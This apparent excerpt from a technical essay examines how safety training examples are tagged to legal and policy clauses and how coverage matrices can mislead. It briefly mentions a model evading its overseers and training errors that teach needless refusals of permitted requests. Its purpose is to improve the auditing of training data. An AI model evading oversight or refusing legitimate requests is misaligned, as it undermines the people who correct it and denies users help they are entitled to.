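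| SB 53 (c): publish a report with each new model | Developer | No |
| SB 53 (d): send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developer | No |
| SB 53 (e): make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Developer | Possibly, if it speaks for the company |
| Mistral: do not buy, sell or transfer API keys or accounts | Customer | Yes, if it manages accounts |
| Mistral: do not use outputs to reverse engineer Mistral's products | Customer | In part |
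| Mistral: do not run security tests on Mistral's products | Customer | Yes, if it can run code |

Six of the eleven rows would rightly stay empty in a training matrix. A demonstration in which the assistant explains California's 30-day deadline would teach the model a fact about the law, but the company could still publish late. Other parts of SB 53 would add more such rows, including the incident reporting, whistleblower protections and public computing cluster listed in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

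If the developer enters those six rows as zeros, clause coverage cannot exceed 5 out of 11, or 45%. If the developer leaves them out, the same training set could reach 100%. Leaving them out is right because the definition of clause coverage includes only trainable clauses, but it gives the developer an incentive to call a difficult clause untrainable. A reviewer therefore needs the list of excluded clauses and a reason for each.

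The first row for SB 53 shows why the reasons matter. The law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the company promises in that framework that the model will refuse to help with biological weapons, the promise is trainable, and the law affects the model's behavior through the company's document. The refusal examples should link to the framework's clause, which should link to SB 53. The framework must also cover the risk that a model gets around its overseers during internal use. The company has the duty to manage that risk, but a rule against the model evading oversight would be trainable wherever the company writes it down.

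Subdivision (e) is harder to classify. If a company's chatbot tells a journalist that its maker has ruled out any catastrophic risk, a court might or might not treat that as the developer's statement, because the section doesn't settle the question. The section also exempts statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith. Until the question is settled, the cautious choice is to treat the clause as trainable.

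A model can be trained on customers' duties only up to a point. A coding agent that probes Mistral's servers at a customer's request is running the security test itself, so its behavior can be trained. With reverse engineering, however, the customer can collect ordinary answers and study them later, and the model breaks no rule by giving them. Training can then cover only how the model responds when the customer reveals the plan.

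Datla and colleagues' figures suggest that the share of trainable clauses varies widely between laws. Their software judged whether each rule could be tested objectively and what evidence the test would need. It marked a third of the 51 rules from the AI Act as testable, but none by checking the system's inputs and outputs. In the privacy rule under HIPAA, an American health law, it marked 66 of 77 rules as testable, 31 of them by checking inputs and outputs. One of those 31 bars the use of genetic information for insurance underwriting.

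HIPAA, a health privacy law that predates chatbots, yields far more rules that a chat could break than the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems. This makes sense because HIPAA governs who may use or disclose information, while those articles mostly govern how a company builds and documents a product. The comparison is only approximate, because a rule can be trainable without being testable from inputs and outputs. For example, checking an agent's tool calls may require logs.

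### How well software splits rules

Lu and colleagues' system, POLARIS, generates safety tests from written rules. Its sources are 16 policies from nine AI companies and the explicit prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. A language model splits each sentence into atomic rules, then identifies who acts, what they do, what they do it to, and whether the rule forbids or requires it. Finally, it writes the rule in first-order logic, a notation for statements about all or some things of a kind. For "Do not compromise the privacy of others", the result is:

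∀p ∀x ∀y (User(x) ∧ Person(y) ∧ Privacy(p, y)) → F(Compromise(x, p))

In words, for every user x, every person y and that person's privacy p, x is forbidden (F) to compromise p. The formula leaves out the word "others", so x and y can be the same person, and a user who shares her own medical history would break the rule. Training examples written from this formula could teach a model to refuse people who want to discuss their own lives.

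Each formula keeps a reference to its source clause, and POLARIS uses the formulas to write at least one test prompt for every clause, so the accuracy of the translation matters. Lu and colleagues used a language model to check it. The model judged 92.06% of the formulas logically correct, and the average score for finer points of meaning was 9.10 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The 92.06% is an average over 13 sources, whose individual figures range from 77.78% for China's rules on synthetic media to 100% for several others. Each source has equal weight, so Cohere's policy, which seems to contain six clauses, counts as much as Anthropic's, which has 82.

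People did less of the checking. Two domain experts labeled the entities, meaning the people and things a rule mentions, in 50 randomly chosen clauses. POLARIS matched their labels exactly 84.7% of the time, and 90.1% of the time when GPT-5 decided which synonyms to accept. This is good evidence that the software can identify entities, but weaker evidence that the whole formula is correct. The judge model could also make the same mistakes as the translator. An automatic filter discards malformed or contradictory formulas, but the privacy formula is neither, so the filter would not remove it.

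*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison. The system, built at the software company SAP, extracts rules from an agent's policy and creates tasks in which a customer's request would break them. Successful runs on those tasks become training examples. To check the extraction, the researchers listed the rules in three policies by hand and compared their list with the system's. Precision is the share of extracted rules that were correct, recall is the share of hand-listed rules that the system found, and F1 combines the two.

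| Policy | Rules listed by hand | Rules extracted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 32 | 40 | 90.0% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Retail customer service | 21 | 24 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Phone and device assistant | 10 | 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All three | 63 | 74 | 94.6% | 92.1% | 93.3% |

In the airline row, 36 of the software's 40 rules were correct (90%), but the software found only 28 of the 32 rules the researchers listed by hand (87.5%). It probably split some rules more finely than the researchers did. The extra rules aren't mistakes, but they would add rows to a coverage matrix.

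The software also got four airline rules wrong and missed four. One of the wrong rules limited passengers to the free bag allowance for their membership and cabin class, but the airline's policy allows extra bags at $50 each. A training example that follows the extracted rule would have the agent turn away a customer willing to pay for an extra bag. The example would carry the number of a real baggage clause and add to that clause's count, while teaching the agent to break the clause.

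Abichandani and colleagues point out that checking tasks against the airline's database doesn't catch such an error, because the customer, the flight and the bags can all be real even when the rule is wrong.

Their extraction prompt also sets the number of rules in advance and asks for rules that apply broadly. When they generate tasks, they keep only the five most important rules, so 35 of the 40 extracted airline rules have no tasks designed to test them. This was reasonable for an experiment with 15 generated tasks per policy. But if a company built its matrix from only the five retained rules, it could fill every row and still leave most of its policy uncovered.

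Laws seem harder to convert into training clauses than company policies. Datla and colleagues' software produced a matching rule for 55% of the AI Act passages that people had marked as containing rules, compared with 71% to 76% for the other three documents. The AI Act sample had only 20 passages, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The software tended to drop qualifiers and nested exceptions, and to assign a duty to the wrong party when the relevant words were in another section. Paragraphs worked better as input than single sentences, which often lacked the qualifier that limited the rule.

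It also confused "may", "should" and "shall", which human labelers struggle to tell apart too. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports a review of rules from one institution's policies that found 12 wrongly labeled as permissions. Ten were obligations containing "may", and two were prohibitions containing "may not".

Hand-checking is practical at this scale. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced person needs five to eight minutes to write out one atomic rule. At that rate, all 405 rules in *Detecting Inconsistencies* would take 34 to 54 hours, or about a week's work. A large AI company could easily spare that time, and every later count depends on this list.

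### A ban that two readers would split differently

Careful reading does not always settle how to split a rule into clauses, because two competent readers can produce lists with no clause in common without either misreading the rule. For example, the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people can be shortened to "do not exploit vulnerable people". One reader might split it by victim, into children, people with dementia, people in debt and people in mourning. Another might split it by conduct, into false deadlines, flattery, repeated pressure and hiding the price.

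Suppose a lender trains its assistant on examples that cover all four kinds of victim, and every example involves a false deadline. The matrix is full if its rows are kinds of victim, but three of its four rows are empty if they are kinds of conduct.

Studies of annotators suggest that such disagreements are common. They usually report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Datla and colleagues' annotators reached 0.83 on whether a passage contains a rule, 0.64 on what harm the rule addresses and, on a similar measure, 0.63 on who has the duty. In *PolicyKG*, three annotators reached 0.844 on whether each of 50 rules was an obligation, a permission or a prohibition.

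Dividing a text into parts produces less stable results. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), people and language models split German administrative documents into single facts. Agreement varied widely for every kind of pair, including pairs of people, even after several rounds of detailed guidelines. Ready-made categories don't remove the disagreement. *Wording Matters* (2026) gave three AI annotators nine kinds of rule to look for in 694 policies on generative AI, and they disagreed on 31.6% of the excerpts.

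People also disagree about whether a given act breaks a rule. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators who judged whether agents had followed policy gave the same verdict 65% to 74% of the time. Their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. None of the automated evaluators matched the human labels better than a baseline that called every run compliant.

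The paper proposes turning each clause into predicates, which are yes-or-no checks on single events in an agent's run, and setting aside whatever remains open to interpretation. For the lender, one predicate could be that once a customer reports losing a job, the agent never tells them about a deadline that isn't in the product database. A program can check that, and both readers would probably accept a violation as exploitation. If the agent instead mentions a real deadline to the same customer three times, whether that is exploitation is a matter of judgment, so the example belongs in a separate row for interpretive cases, with a note of who decided and why.

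But the predicates are narrower than the ban. An agent could satisfy all of them and still exploit people in a way they don't describe, so the matrix should not show the ban as covered just because its predicates have examples.

It would help if each tag stored the official clause number, which everyone can agree on, and the developer's own subdivision of the clause, with a version number. The lender could then publish its subdivisions along with its percentages. A regulator who preferred to sort by conduct could re-sort the lender's examples and find the three empty rows.

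## What a clause tag asserts about a training example, and how often it is right

A provenance tag links a safety training example to one of the developer's trainable clauses by naming the clause and its version. Whoever attaches the tag is claiming that the clause applies to the situation in the example, that the good answer treats the clause correctly, and that both are true of the version named. Any of these claims can be false. Attaching the tag does not imply that training on the example changed the model, which needs separate evidence.

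### Source records and harm labels

Data provenance usually means where data came from, under what licence, and whether the people in it consented. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI companies on openness, covers how users learn that a developer trains models on their data. A contractor who writes an example about a refund could leave a complete record of this kind, but it would not show which clause the example serves.

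A harm-category label, such as "privacy" or "violence", comes closer but gives only the topic. Under the rule on inferring people's emotions, "privacy" fits both an example in which the model declines to judge whether an employee is angry and one in which it helps the school counselor. A developer who sorted by the label would count the two together, even though they call for opposite behavior.

### A full tag record

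Suppose a customer of the shop with the $200 approval rule wants $350 back for a coat she sent as a gift. She also asks where the recipient lives now. The agent's trajectory has six steps:

1. The customer makes her request.
2. The agent opens the order, and the result includes the recipient's new address.
3. The agent asks a supervisor to approve the refund.
4. The supervisor approves it.
5. The agent pays.
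6. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way and that it can't share another customer's address.

This trajectory needs two tags (the details are invented):

| Field | Tag for the refund | Tag for the address |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | 4.2 Get a human's approval before refunding more than $200 | 4.1 Never give one customer's address to another |
| Text version | 2 | 2 |
| Relation | Duty carried out | Violation refused |
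| Steps concerned | 3 to 5 | 6 |
| Assigned by | The model that wrote the example, from the clause in its prompt | A classifier model, two weeks later |
| Reviewer | A member of the policy team, who agreed | None yet |

The step numbers save a reviewer from reading a long run to find the one relevant action. They also let a program catch some errors. If the payment is at step 2, before the approval, the example teaches the violation. If a tagging method proves unreliable, such as a classifier that misreads clause 4.1, staff can use the "assigned by" field to pull out every tag it assigned.

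The relation needs more values than the two in the table. A $180 refund that the agent pays at once is a permitted near-miss, because it resembles the regulated case but falls below the limit. If version 3 of the policy exempted product recalls, paying a $350 refund on a recalled heater without approval would be an exception. An agent trained only on the duty and the refusal might ask a supervisor about every refund. The version also matters, because an example in which the agent seeks approval for the heater refund would be correct under version 2 but needlessly cautious under version 3.

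In a preference pair, each answer needs its own relation, since the worse one usually breaks the clause that the better one keeps.

### Reinforcement learning puts the rule in the grader

In a reinforcement-learning task, the tag belongs on the grader, or better, on each check in it, because the task has no stored answer to tag and the rule affects the model's attempts through the grader. A grader for the coat refund might check that approval came before payment (clause 4.2), that the final message omits the address (clause 4.1), and that the tone is polite. The tone check is an orphan because the shop's policy has no clause on tone, but it would still shape the model's behavior.

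The weight of each check matters too. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model to choose from a list the policy that applies to an agent's trajectory, then judge whether the behavior was safe. Its grader gives 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for the right policy and 0.6 for the right verdict. A correctly formatted response with the right verdict but the wrong policy therefore earns 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the reverse. If a tag recorded only the policy's name, a reader might assume that the training rewarded little besides choosing that policy.

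Tagging the checks also takes less work than tagging the attempts. The guard made 16 attempts at each of the 14,425 tasks, so one pass produced 230,800 attempts, all scored by the same three checks.

### When the generator assigns the tag

A tag is easiest to assign when a model writes the example from a clause, because the clause is already in the prompt. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from IBM. A company writes its policy in a fixed format that numbers each risk and lists what the reply cannot contain and what it may contain. In one sample policy, risk 10.3 covers requests from or about minors who want beer.

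A language model writes harmful requests from the first list, and software removes near-duplicates. Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier, then keeps only the requests it classifies as unsafe under the policy. The language model writes refusals guided by the lists, and the classifier keeps only those it classifies as safe.

The typical error is drift, when the generator is meant to test a clause but writes an example that doesn't. Baracaldo and colleagues found that the open models they used could not easily write malicious requests for some risks. In those cases their earlier pipeline, which did not use policies, produced harmless requests without warning. A tag on those examples would have correctly recorded what the developer intended but misdescribed what the requests contained.

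The classifier catches some of this drift, but it also removes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. According to IBM's documentation for the generator, *Safety Refusal*, the aim is to keep requests that are "genuinely policy-violating, not borderline edge cases". That makes sense for a set of refusals, because a model trained on refusals of harmless requests learns to refuse too much. But every remaining example then has the same relation to its clause, and the developer has to get permitted near-misses from another source.

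A wrong setting can also mislabel a whole batch. One sample configuration in the paper selects the policy file on financial crimes but names the risk as discrimination at work. This may only be a mistake in the illustration, but in a real run the software would either reject the combination or give every example the mismatched tag. A reviewer who compared a few examples with each other would not notice the error, because their tags would be consistent.

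IBM's tags could also be more precise. Risk 10.3 contains four separate prohibitions, including ones on instructions for obtaining alcohol and ways around age checks, but they aren't numbered individually. A hundred examples tagged 10.3 could all be about fake identity cards.

The version field has a similar problem. Baracaldo and colleagues say that auditors required version tracking when IBM Research certified its model development under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. But their paper defines the field as the version of the file format, and in their own trial they used folders to track policy changes. A tag that copied the field could therefore stay the same after lawyers rewrote the rule. People probably won't fix this by hand, since the legal, security and AI staff who tried the format largely ignored such fields, so software should fill them in.

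The tags survive only if the developer keeps the full output file, which stores the name of the risk, its group and the policy version with each example. The fine-tuning file contains only the request and the response, so a team that archived only that file would have lost the tags. IBM released the tools and sample policies, so outsiders can at least generate their own tagged data and inspect it.

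### When someone adds the tag afterwards

Tags added to existing data have a different weakness. Whoever assigns them must choose a clause for every example, and some clause will nearly always look close enough.

Jiang and colleagues generated more than 20,000 agent trajectories before writing any policies. They grouped the trajectories by the kind of operation, such as sending external messages, and wrote a policy for each group. When a trajectory didn't fit, they revised a policy or, for a distinct kind of operation, added a new one. They ended up with 30 policies containing 358 clauses. This is a reasonable way to build a training set for a guard, but a company that tagged its data this way would never find an orphan example, one with no policy, because it would have written the policies to fit the examples.

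After training, the guard chose a different policy from the one the researchers had assigned for 1.4% of the validation trajectories, down from 8.7% before reinforcement learning. These figures don't measure how often the researchers' assignments were right.

Jiang and colleagues say that they released the training data and the policy library, so examples can still be traced to whole policies, which average 12 clauses each, but not to individual clauses. The researchers shuffled and renumbered the policies in every example so that the guard couldn't learn to favor a particular number. Policy 1 may be about external messages in one example and about deleting files in the next. Anyone reusing the tags would have to match policies by their text, unless the files also keep the original numbers.

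*SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete link, from work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. The team trained a model to spot risky accounts under roughly a hundred policies. They gave a larger model the rules and the features of real accounts, and for each account it wrote a chain of reasoning from feature to clause to decision. The chain checks for signs of risk, then for exemptions, then gives a verdict. If an account posts the same debt-relief offer fifty times, for example, the larger model might match it to a fraud clause and then check whether an exemption applies. The clause is part of the text that the smaller model learns from, and the exemption check supplies something close to the relation field.

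A separate judge model scored each chain for faithfulness to the clause, and only high-quality chains entered the training data. Wu and colleagues don't report how many chains failed or how often the judge model agreed with people. The judge model also can't establish that the clause was the real reason for the verdict. The researchers cite evidence that models often rationalize conclusions they have already reached, which is one reason the researchers don't use such reasoning to measure the finished model's confidence.

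The chains make up 22,674 of the 101,669 documents in this stage of training. In the next stage, 40,989 examples pair the policies and an account's features with only a verdict, and the finished model also gives only a verdict. The company released no data, code or model, so nobody outside the company can trace a verdict back to a clause.

### Cases collected for 12,985 rules

The largest public attempt to tie rules to examples is *OmniCompliance-100K*, from March 2026, which pairs 12,985 rules with 106,009 cases. Most of the cases describe real actions by companies and institutions, so a developer would still have to turn them into training examples. The researchers gave an AI search agent one rule at a time, and it looked for matching cases, wrote a neutral account of each and marked it as violating or complying with the rule. The data therefore include a simple form of the relation field,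 with 65,624 cases marked as violations and 40,385 as compliance.

To check the pairings, three AI models and three doctoral students in computational linguistics scored how relevant each rule was to its case. A score of 1 meant no connection, 2 a distant relationship, and 3 that the rule applied directly. The students scored 30 cases from each of the 74 laws and policies. The table gives the results for some of these texts as percentages.

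| Text | Rules | Cases | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1,245 | 11,205 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 92.8 |
| SB 53 (California, AI) | 166 | 1,501 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| GDPR (EU, privacy) | 667 | 6,065 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| CCPA (California, privacy) | 509 | 4,572 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 85.6 |
| HIPAA (US, health privacy) | 1,436 | 12,913 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
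| China's generative AI measures | 100 | 893 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Reddit's policies | 977 | 8,832 | 83.3 | 78.1 | 89.4 | 82.6 |
| OpenAI's policies | 199 | 1,793 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.5 | 90.4 |
| All 74 texts | 12,985 | 106,009 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 91.8 |

The percentages in the last row were converted from three-point scores, so a figure of about 92% doesn't mean that 92% of the tags are right. The paper doesn't explain the conversion, but the students' figures for single laws fit one in which 1, 2 and 3 count as 0, 50 and 100. If that is the conversion, between 8% and 16% of the students' ratings fell short of "directly applicable" overall, and between 14% and 29% did for the CCPA. With only thirty cases per text, a gap of a few points between two laws could be chance.

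The bigger limitation is that the raters judged only relevance. A rule can apply directly to a case even if the agent wrongly marked compliance as a violation. As a rough check on the verdicts, the researchers later gave neutral accounts of the cases to Grok-4.1, the model the search agent ran on, and asked whether the conduct was permitted. Its average F1 score against the stored verdicts was 85.6%. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information rather than error, because the model had seen each case's outcome while searching but not during this test. Missing information would still be a problem for a developer who built training examples from the accounts.

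The case counts are also suspicious. Every text in the table has almost exactly nine cases per rule. The instructions asked for eight to ten examples per rule, and for "closely analogous" ones if there were no exact matches. So the agent nearly always filled its quota, whether or not anybody had ever broken the rule. SB 53 has 1,501 cases, but it took effect on January 1, 2026, about two months before the dataset appeared, so hardly any of them can be about conduct that the law covered.

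The six records printed in the paper show what this does to individual tags. Three concern conduct from before the law in question:

- A border surveillance project that ran from 2017 to 2020 appears as complying with the EU AI Act, which dates from 2024.
- The French company Mistral appears as violating SB 53 through the thin documentation of models it released in 2023 and 2024. The "rule" it supposedly broke is an introductory statement that voluntary reporting has been inconsistent, which places no duty on anybody.
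- The Dutch bank ING appears as violating a 2024 EU directive through slow responses between 2010 and 2016. The passage sets time limits for the government units that exchange financial intelligence, and a bank isn't one of them.

Six records are too few for an error rate, and the researchers probably chose them to illustrate the range of laws. A loose analogy may also be good training material, since a model could learn from ING's delays why prompt answers to investigators matter. But the record lists ING as violating a directive that didn't exist, so it would be worthless as compliance evidence. A relation value of "analogous" would have let the researchers keep the case without the false claim.

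### One example, several clauses

Each case in OmniCompliance-100K also lists the laws that apply to it, which need not include the rule that the agent searched for. In one record, the agent started from Article 15(2) of the GDPR, which gives people the right to know how a company protects data that it sends abroad. The agent found an investigation of WhatsApp, whose record cites Articles 13 and 46. The researchers store such links as a chain from the rule searched for, to the case, to the rule that the case cites.

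In the chains the researchers collected for the GDPR, Articles 5 to 11, 32, 33 and 44 had strong links to nearly all the other articles. Articles 5 to 11 set out the law's general principles, and Articles 32, 33 and 44 cover security, breach notices and transfers abroad. Neighboring articles were also often linked. The links were plotted on a logarithmic scale, which makes weak ones look stronger than they are. If the busiest pair of articles shared a thousand cases, a pair that looks half as strong would share only about thirty.

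A single-clause tag therefore usually leaves something out. If the WhatsApp case became a training example with one tag, it would count toward Article 15 but not Articles 13 or 46. If developers instead tagged every clause that applies, the general principles would be tagged on examples of all kinds, and a high count would be weak evidence that anyone had written an example with those principles in mind. Listing all the clauses and marking the one that prompted the example would help.

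A single action can fall under several clauses. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a test database. The agent reads a file of passwords and emails them to an outside address without asking the user. Three clauses of the external messaging policy apply to that email. They require authorization for any external message, explicit confirmation before disclosing credentials, and confirmation of the final content and recipients when the stakes are high. The written judgment mentions only the first two requirements, so a clause-level tag taken from it would probably be incomplete.

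The same project offers some indirect evidence that one policy per trajectory is too few. When the list of candidates grew from 10 policies to 50, the guard found the assigned policy less often (97.1%, down from 99.4%), but its average F1 score for detecting unsafe behavior rose from 86.1 to 87.9, possibly because other policies helped. During training, the guard also went from retrieving about 1.9 policies per trajectory to 3.2, and it almost never retrieved the planted decoys. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grader didn't penalize extra policies.

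### When two clauses conflict

IBM's sample policies include two that conflict. Risk 10.3, for places where adults may drink, calls for a refusal when a minor asks about getting beer, but allows the reply to mention the legal drinking age. Risk 11.1, for places that prohibit alcohol, calls for a polite change of subject and forbids any information about alcoholic drinks.

Suppose a travel company uses both policies and trains one assistant for all its destinations. A fifteen-year-old asks where to buy a beer, and the assistant says it can't help with alcohol but that the café by the harbor makes good lemonade. That reply satisfies clauses 10.3 and 11.1, so both tags are correct. If the generator adds a sentence about the legal drinking age, the tag for 10.3 is still correct, but the tag for 11.1 probably isn't.

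Sometimes no reply can satisfy both clauses. Suppose the company also has a rule (invented here) that the assistant must give first-aid information in an emergency. In a place that prohibits alcohol, a teenager writes that his friend drank most of a bottle of vodka and won't wake up. A good reply tells him to call an ambulance and lay his friend on his side, and warns him that this much vodka can kill. On a literal reading, the warning breaks 11.1.

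The example is still useful for both clauses, because it shows when to follow one and when the other is overridden. But listing the two clause numbers without saying how the example relates to each would be misleading, because someone who collected every example tagged 11.1 to train refusals would include a reply that does what 11.1 forbids. The tag for the emergency rule should read "duty carried out", and the tag for 11.1 should read "overridden", with a pointer to the clause that gives emergencies priority.

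If no such clause exists, the example's author has made a policy decision. The decision is surely right in this case, but the policy's owner should hear about it, as with a derived requirement in aircraft software.

In reinforcement learning, a check for the emergency rule would reward the warning about vodka, while a check for 11.1 would penalize it. What the model learned would depend on the relative weights of the two checks, and whoever set those weights may not have considered emergencies.

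Software can find some of these conflicts in advance. IBM's tool compares policies by topic and flags a serious conflict when one permits what another forbids. Baracaldo and colleagues advise having experts check the results. The tool should catch pairs like the two alcohol policies. But it treats policies on different topics as unlikely to conflict, so it could easily miss a clash between a rule about alcohol and a rule about first aid. Jiang and colleagues leave conflicts between policies to future work.

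## Coverage matrices and what an empty or filled cell means

A developer can count tagged examples in a coverage matrix like the shop's, which had three rows. A real policy may need hundreds, and managers and auditors will want a single figure for the whole table. The usual choice would be clause coverage.

### Calculating clause coverage

The formula is:

clause coverage = trainable clauses with at least *k* valid examples ÷ all trainable clauses

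An example is valid if all the claims in its tag are true. The developer chooses *k*.

Take an invented policy with 120 clauses, of which 30 bind only the company and 90 are trainable. The table gives the developer's counts.

| What a clause needs to count as covered | Clauses that have it | Share of the 90 trainable clauses | Share of all 120 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 valid example | 81 | 90% | 67.5% |
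| At least 20 valid examples | 54 | 60% | 45% |
| At least 20, including permitted near-misses | 36 | 40% | 30% |

The developer could truthfully report any of these six percentages, so a coverage figure means little without its *k*, its denominator and any further conditions. The counts behind the percentages are more useful to the staff because they separate clauses that need different work. Nine trainable clauses have no examples, 27 have between 1 and 19, and 18 have plenty of examples but none in which the model may go ahead.

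Nobody has a good rule for choosing *k*. A clause that requires a fixed notice at the start of every chat may need only a few examples, while "Be unobjectionable if shared with children" may need thousands. Setting *k* at 1 is fragile. If one tag in ten is wrong, a clause with a single example has a 10% chance of having no valid examples. With three examples the chance falls to one in a thousand if the errors are independent, but they may not be, since one wrong setting in a generator could mislabel all three.

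A higher threshold can leave few cells filled. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, describe a way to train small guard models for individual rules. They looked for suitable rules in a public benchmark of dialogues that annotators had checked against custom policies, but only two of the 278 rules in its test set had at least 20 annotated dialogues and at least one violation. Even at *k* = 1, a large dataset can leave cells empty. OmniCompliance-100K has 1,020 cases for its 1,342 MITRE rules, so coverage can't exceed 76% if each case counts for one rule.

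The denominator can also be wrong. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which a weaker claim was mistaken for a stronger one, including a software release check that passed on tests it had never run. It argues that existing tools check a claim against whatever set of items they receive, and that none establishes whether the claim is about that set. In seven of the nine cases, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the problem.

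A coverage matrix can reach 100% while missing clauses, because it only counts clauses that have rows. Software that extracted rules from an airline's policy missed four of the 32 that people had listed by hand, so a matrix built from its output would have no rows for those four. Comparing the rows with the policy's own numbering would take minutes and would catch any numbered clause that was missing altogether.

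### Why a cell might be empty

A zero can have several causes, and only one of them is a reason to add examples. The shop could replace its zeros with entries like these (clauses other than 4.2 and 4.3 are newly invented for this example).

| Cause | Example from the shop | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the examples | 4.3 Confirm a customer's identity before deleting an account | 0 |
| The clause binds only the company | Keep refund records for seven years | Not trainable, with the reason |
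| Another safeguard handles the behavior | 4.2, if the payment system rejects large refunds that lack a supervisor's code | The safeguard and its test results |
| The team left the cell empty on purpose | A clause held back to see whether the agent learns it from the others | Held out, with who decided and why |

The second entry takes a clause out of the denominator. The third and fourth shouldn't, because the model could still break those clauses.

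Safeguards also differ in reliability. A payment system that requires a code will stop nearly every unapproved refund, but a guard model makes mistakes. Mazza and Levi trained guards for the two rules they had found, one requiring an assistant to redirect a user who repeats the same message three times and the other forbidding it to disclose employees' GPS coordinates. On human-curated test dialogues, their best guard was right 96% of the time for the first rule and 87% for the second. An entry that listed the GPS guard without its 87% accuracy would make it look as reliable as the payment system.

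A safeguard may also cover only part of the behavior. If the payment system blocks the refund, the agent might still tell the customer that the money is on its way.

Some omissions are sensible, such as the two charter clauses that Baines and colleagues held back for testing. Other cells may be left empty because the data would be dangerous. A demonstration in which the model refuses to help make a nerve agent is harmless, but a preference pair for the same clause also needs a worse answer, and the most realistic one would contain instructions for making the agent. A developer might reasonably leave that cell empty and rely on demonstrations and graded tasks.

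### What a filled cell can hide

The third task in Mazza and Levi's project was to check whether a research plan written by an AI followed its instructions. Their source data had 112 plans meant to show violations, and all of them had the same fault, a missing marker at the end. A coverage matrix would have shown 112 examples in the cell for violations, although they illustrated only one way to break the instructions. The researchers restored the markers, and for their test set they had a person introduce different faults into copies of 82 of the plans.

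Duplicates inflate a cell's count in much the same way, but they are easier to remove because a program can discard examples with nearly identical wording and count the rest. That wouldn't have helped with the 112 plans, which could have covered quite different topics while sharing one fault.

An example can also comply with a clause that never came up. When a dialogue complied with a whole policy, Mazza and Levi counted it as complying with every rule in that policy. That is a fair way to label test data for a guard, which also has to recognize harmless dialogues. But many of these dialogues would be nearly useless as training data for particular rules. A chat about a late parcel complies with the ban on disclosing GPS coordinates, but a model would learn nothing about the ban from it.

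Quality checks can remove the difficult cases from a cell without lowering its count. One of Mazza and Levi's generated dialogues was meant to test whether, under the rule on repeated messages, a question counts as a repeat when one word changes to its opposite. A user asks whether adding selections to a combined bet raises the payout, then whether adding them lowers it, then whether removing them lowers it. Two judge models disagreed about whether these were the same question, so the generator rewrote the dialogue and made the third question about cashing out early. The judges accepted the new version, but the user now asks about selections only twice, so the rule isn't triggered whether or not those two questions count as the same. The example still counts toward the category of opposite words but no longer tests it.

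Tags can also put an example in the wrong row. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model from the Chinese company Ant Group, used several models to label the training data and checked whether they agreed on both the safe-or-unsafe decision and the category of risk. The labels were more than 90% accurate against human annotations, but that figure covers only the safe-or-unsafe decision. The category would determine the row, and with more than 80 fine-grained types of risk, there are many more ways to get it wrong.

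The tasks in a cell can also all use the same tool. The shop has 30 graded tasks for clause 4.2, and all of them might use the payment tool. If the agent can also issue gift cards, the cell doesn't show whether any task required it to ask for approval before sending a $350 gift card.

### Orphan examples

Even a matrix with accurate cells leaves out orphan examples, which have no clause or belong to one that the company has since retired. A program can list them by checking each example's tag against the current version of the text. Someone then has to read them and decide whether to delete them, attach them to an existing clause or write a new clause for them.

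The shop has 110 tagged examples in its table and 60 orphans, the refusals to discuss a competitor's prices. The orphans are 35% of its safety training data. Clause coverage is two out of three whether the shop keeps or deletes the orphans, so their share needs to appear beside the coverage figure.

An orphan may mean that the policy is incomplete. If the shop's data included demonstrations in which the assistant won't tell a caller when a particular employee finishes work, those examples would be sensible, and the policy team should probably add a clause to cover them. The share of orphans also depends on how broad the clauses are. If the shop added a clause saying "act responsibly", staff could attach every orphan to it and report that none remained.

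### More columns

The examples in a filled cell may all involve the same tool. Adding columns for tools would show this, and columns for the setting, the language and whether the model should refuse or go ahead would show similar gaps.

Filling the language columns takes more than translation, which can weaken a harmful intent or change the correct label. *SingGuard* extended its Chinese and English data to other languages, then rechecked every translated sample for these problems and discarded those whose intent no longer matched the category. A developer therefore can't copy the English counts into the Portuguese column.

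For permitted cases, the team generated harmless prompts to contrast with the harmful ones in each category. It also relabeled the same content under edited rules, so an unsafe sample could become safe if a rule gained an exemption. The sample would then move from the violations column to the permitted-cases column though its text is unchanged, which is another reason to record the rule's version.

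Each new set of columns multiplies the number of cells. Suppose the company with 90 trainable clauses tracks five tools, four settings, six languages and three kinds of case: a user asks the agent to break the rule, the rule applies but nobody mentions it, or the agent is free to go ahead. That gives 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 360 cells for each clause and 32,400 in all. At 20 examples per cell, the company would need 648,000 examples. Most of the table would stay empty, as with the runway sign images, which covered at most 552 of their 1,296 combinations. Some combinations are impossible, such as a clause about refunds paired with a calendar tool.

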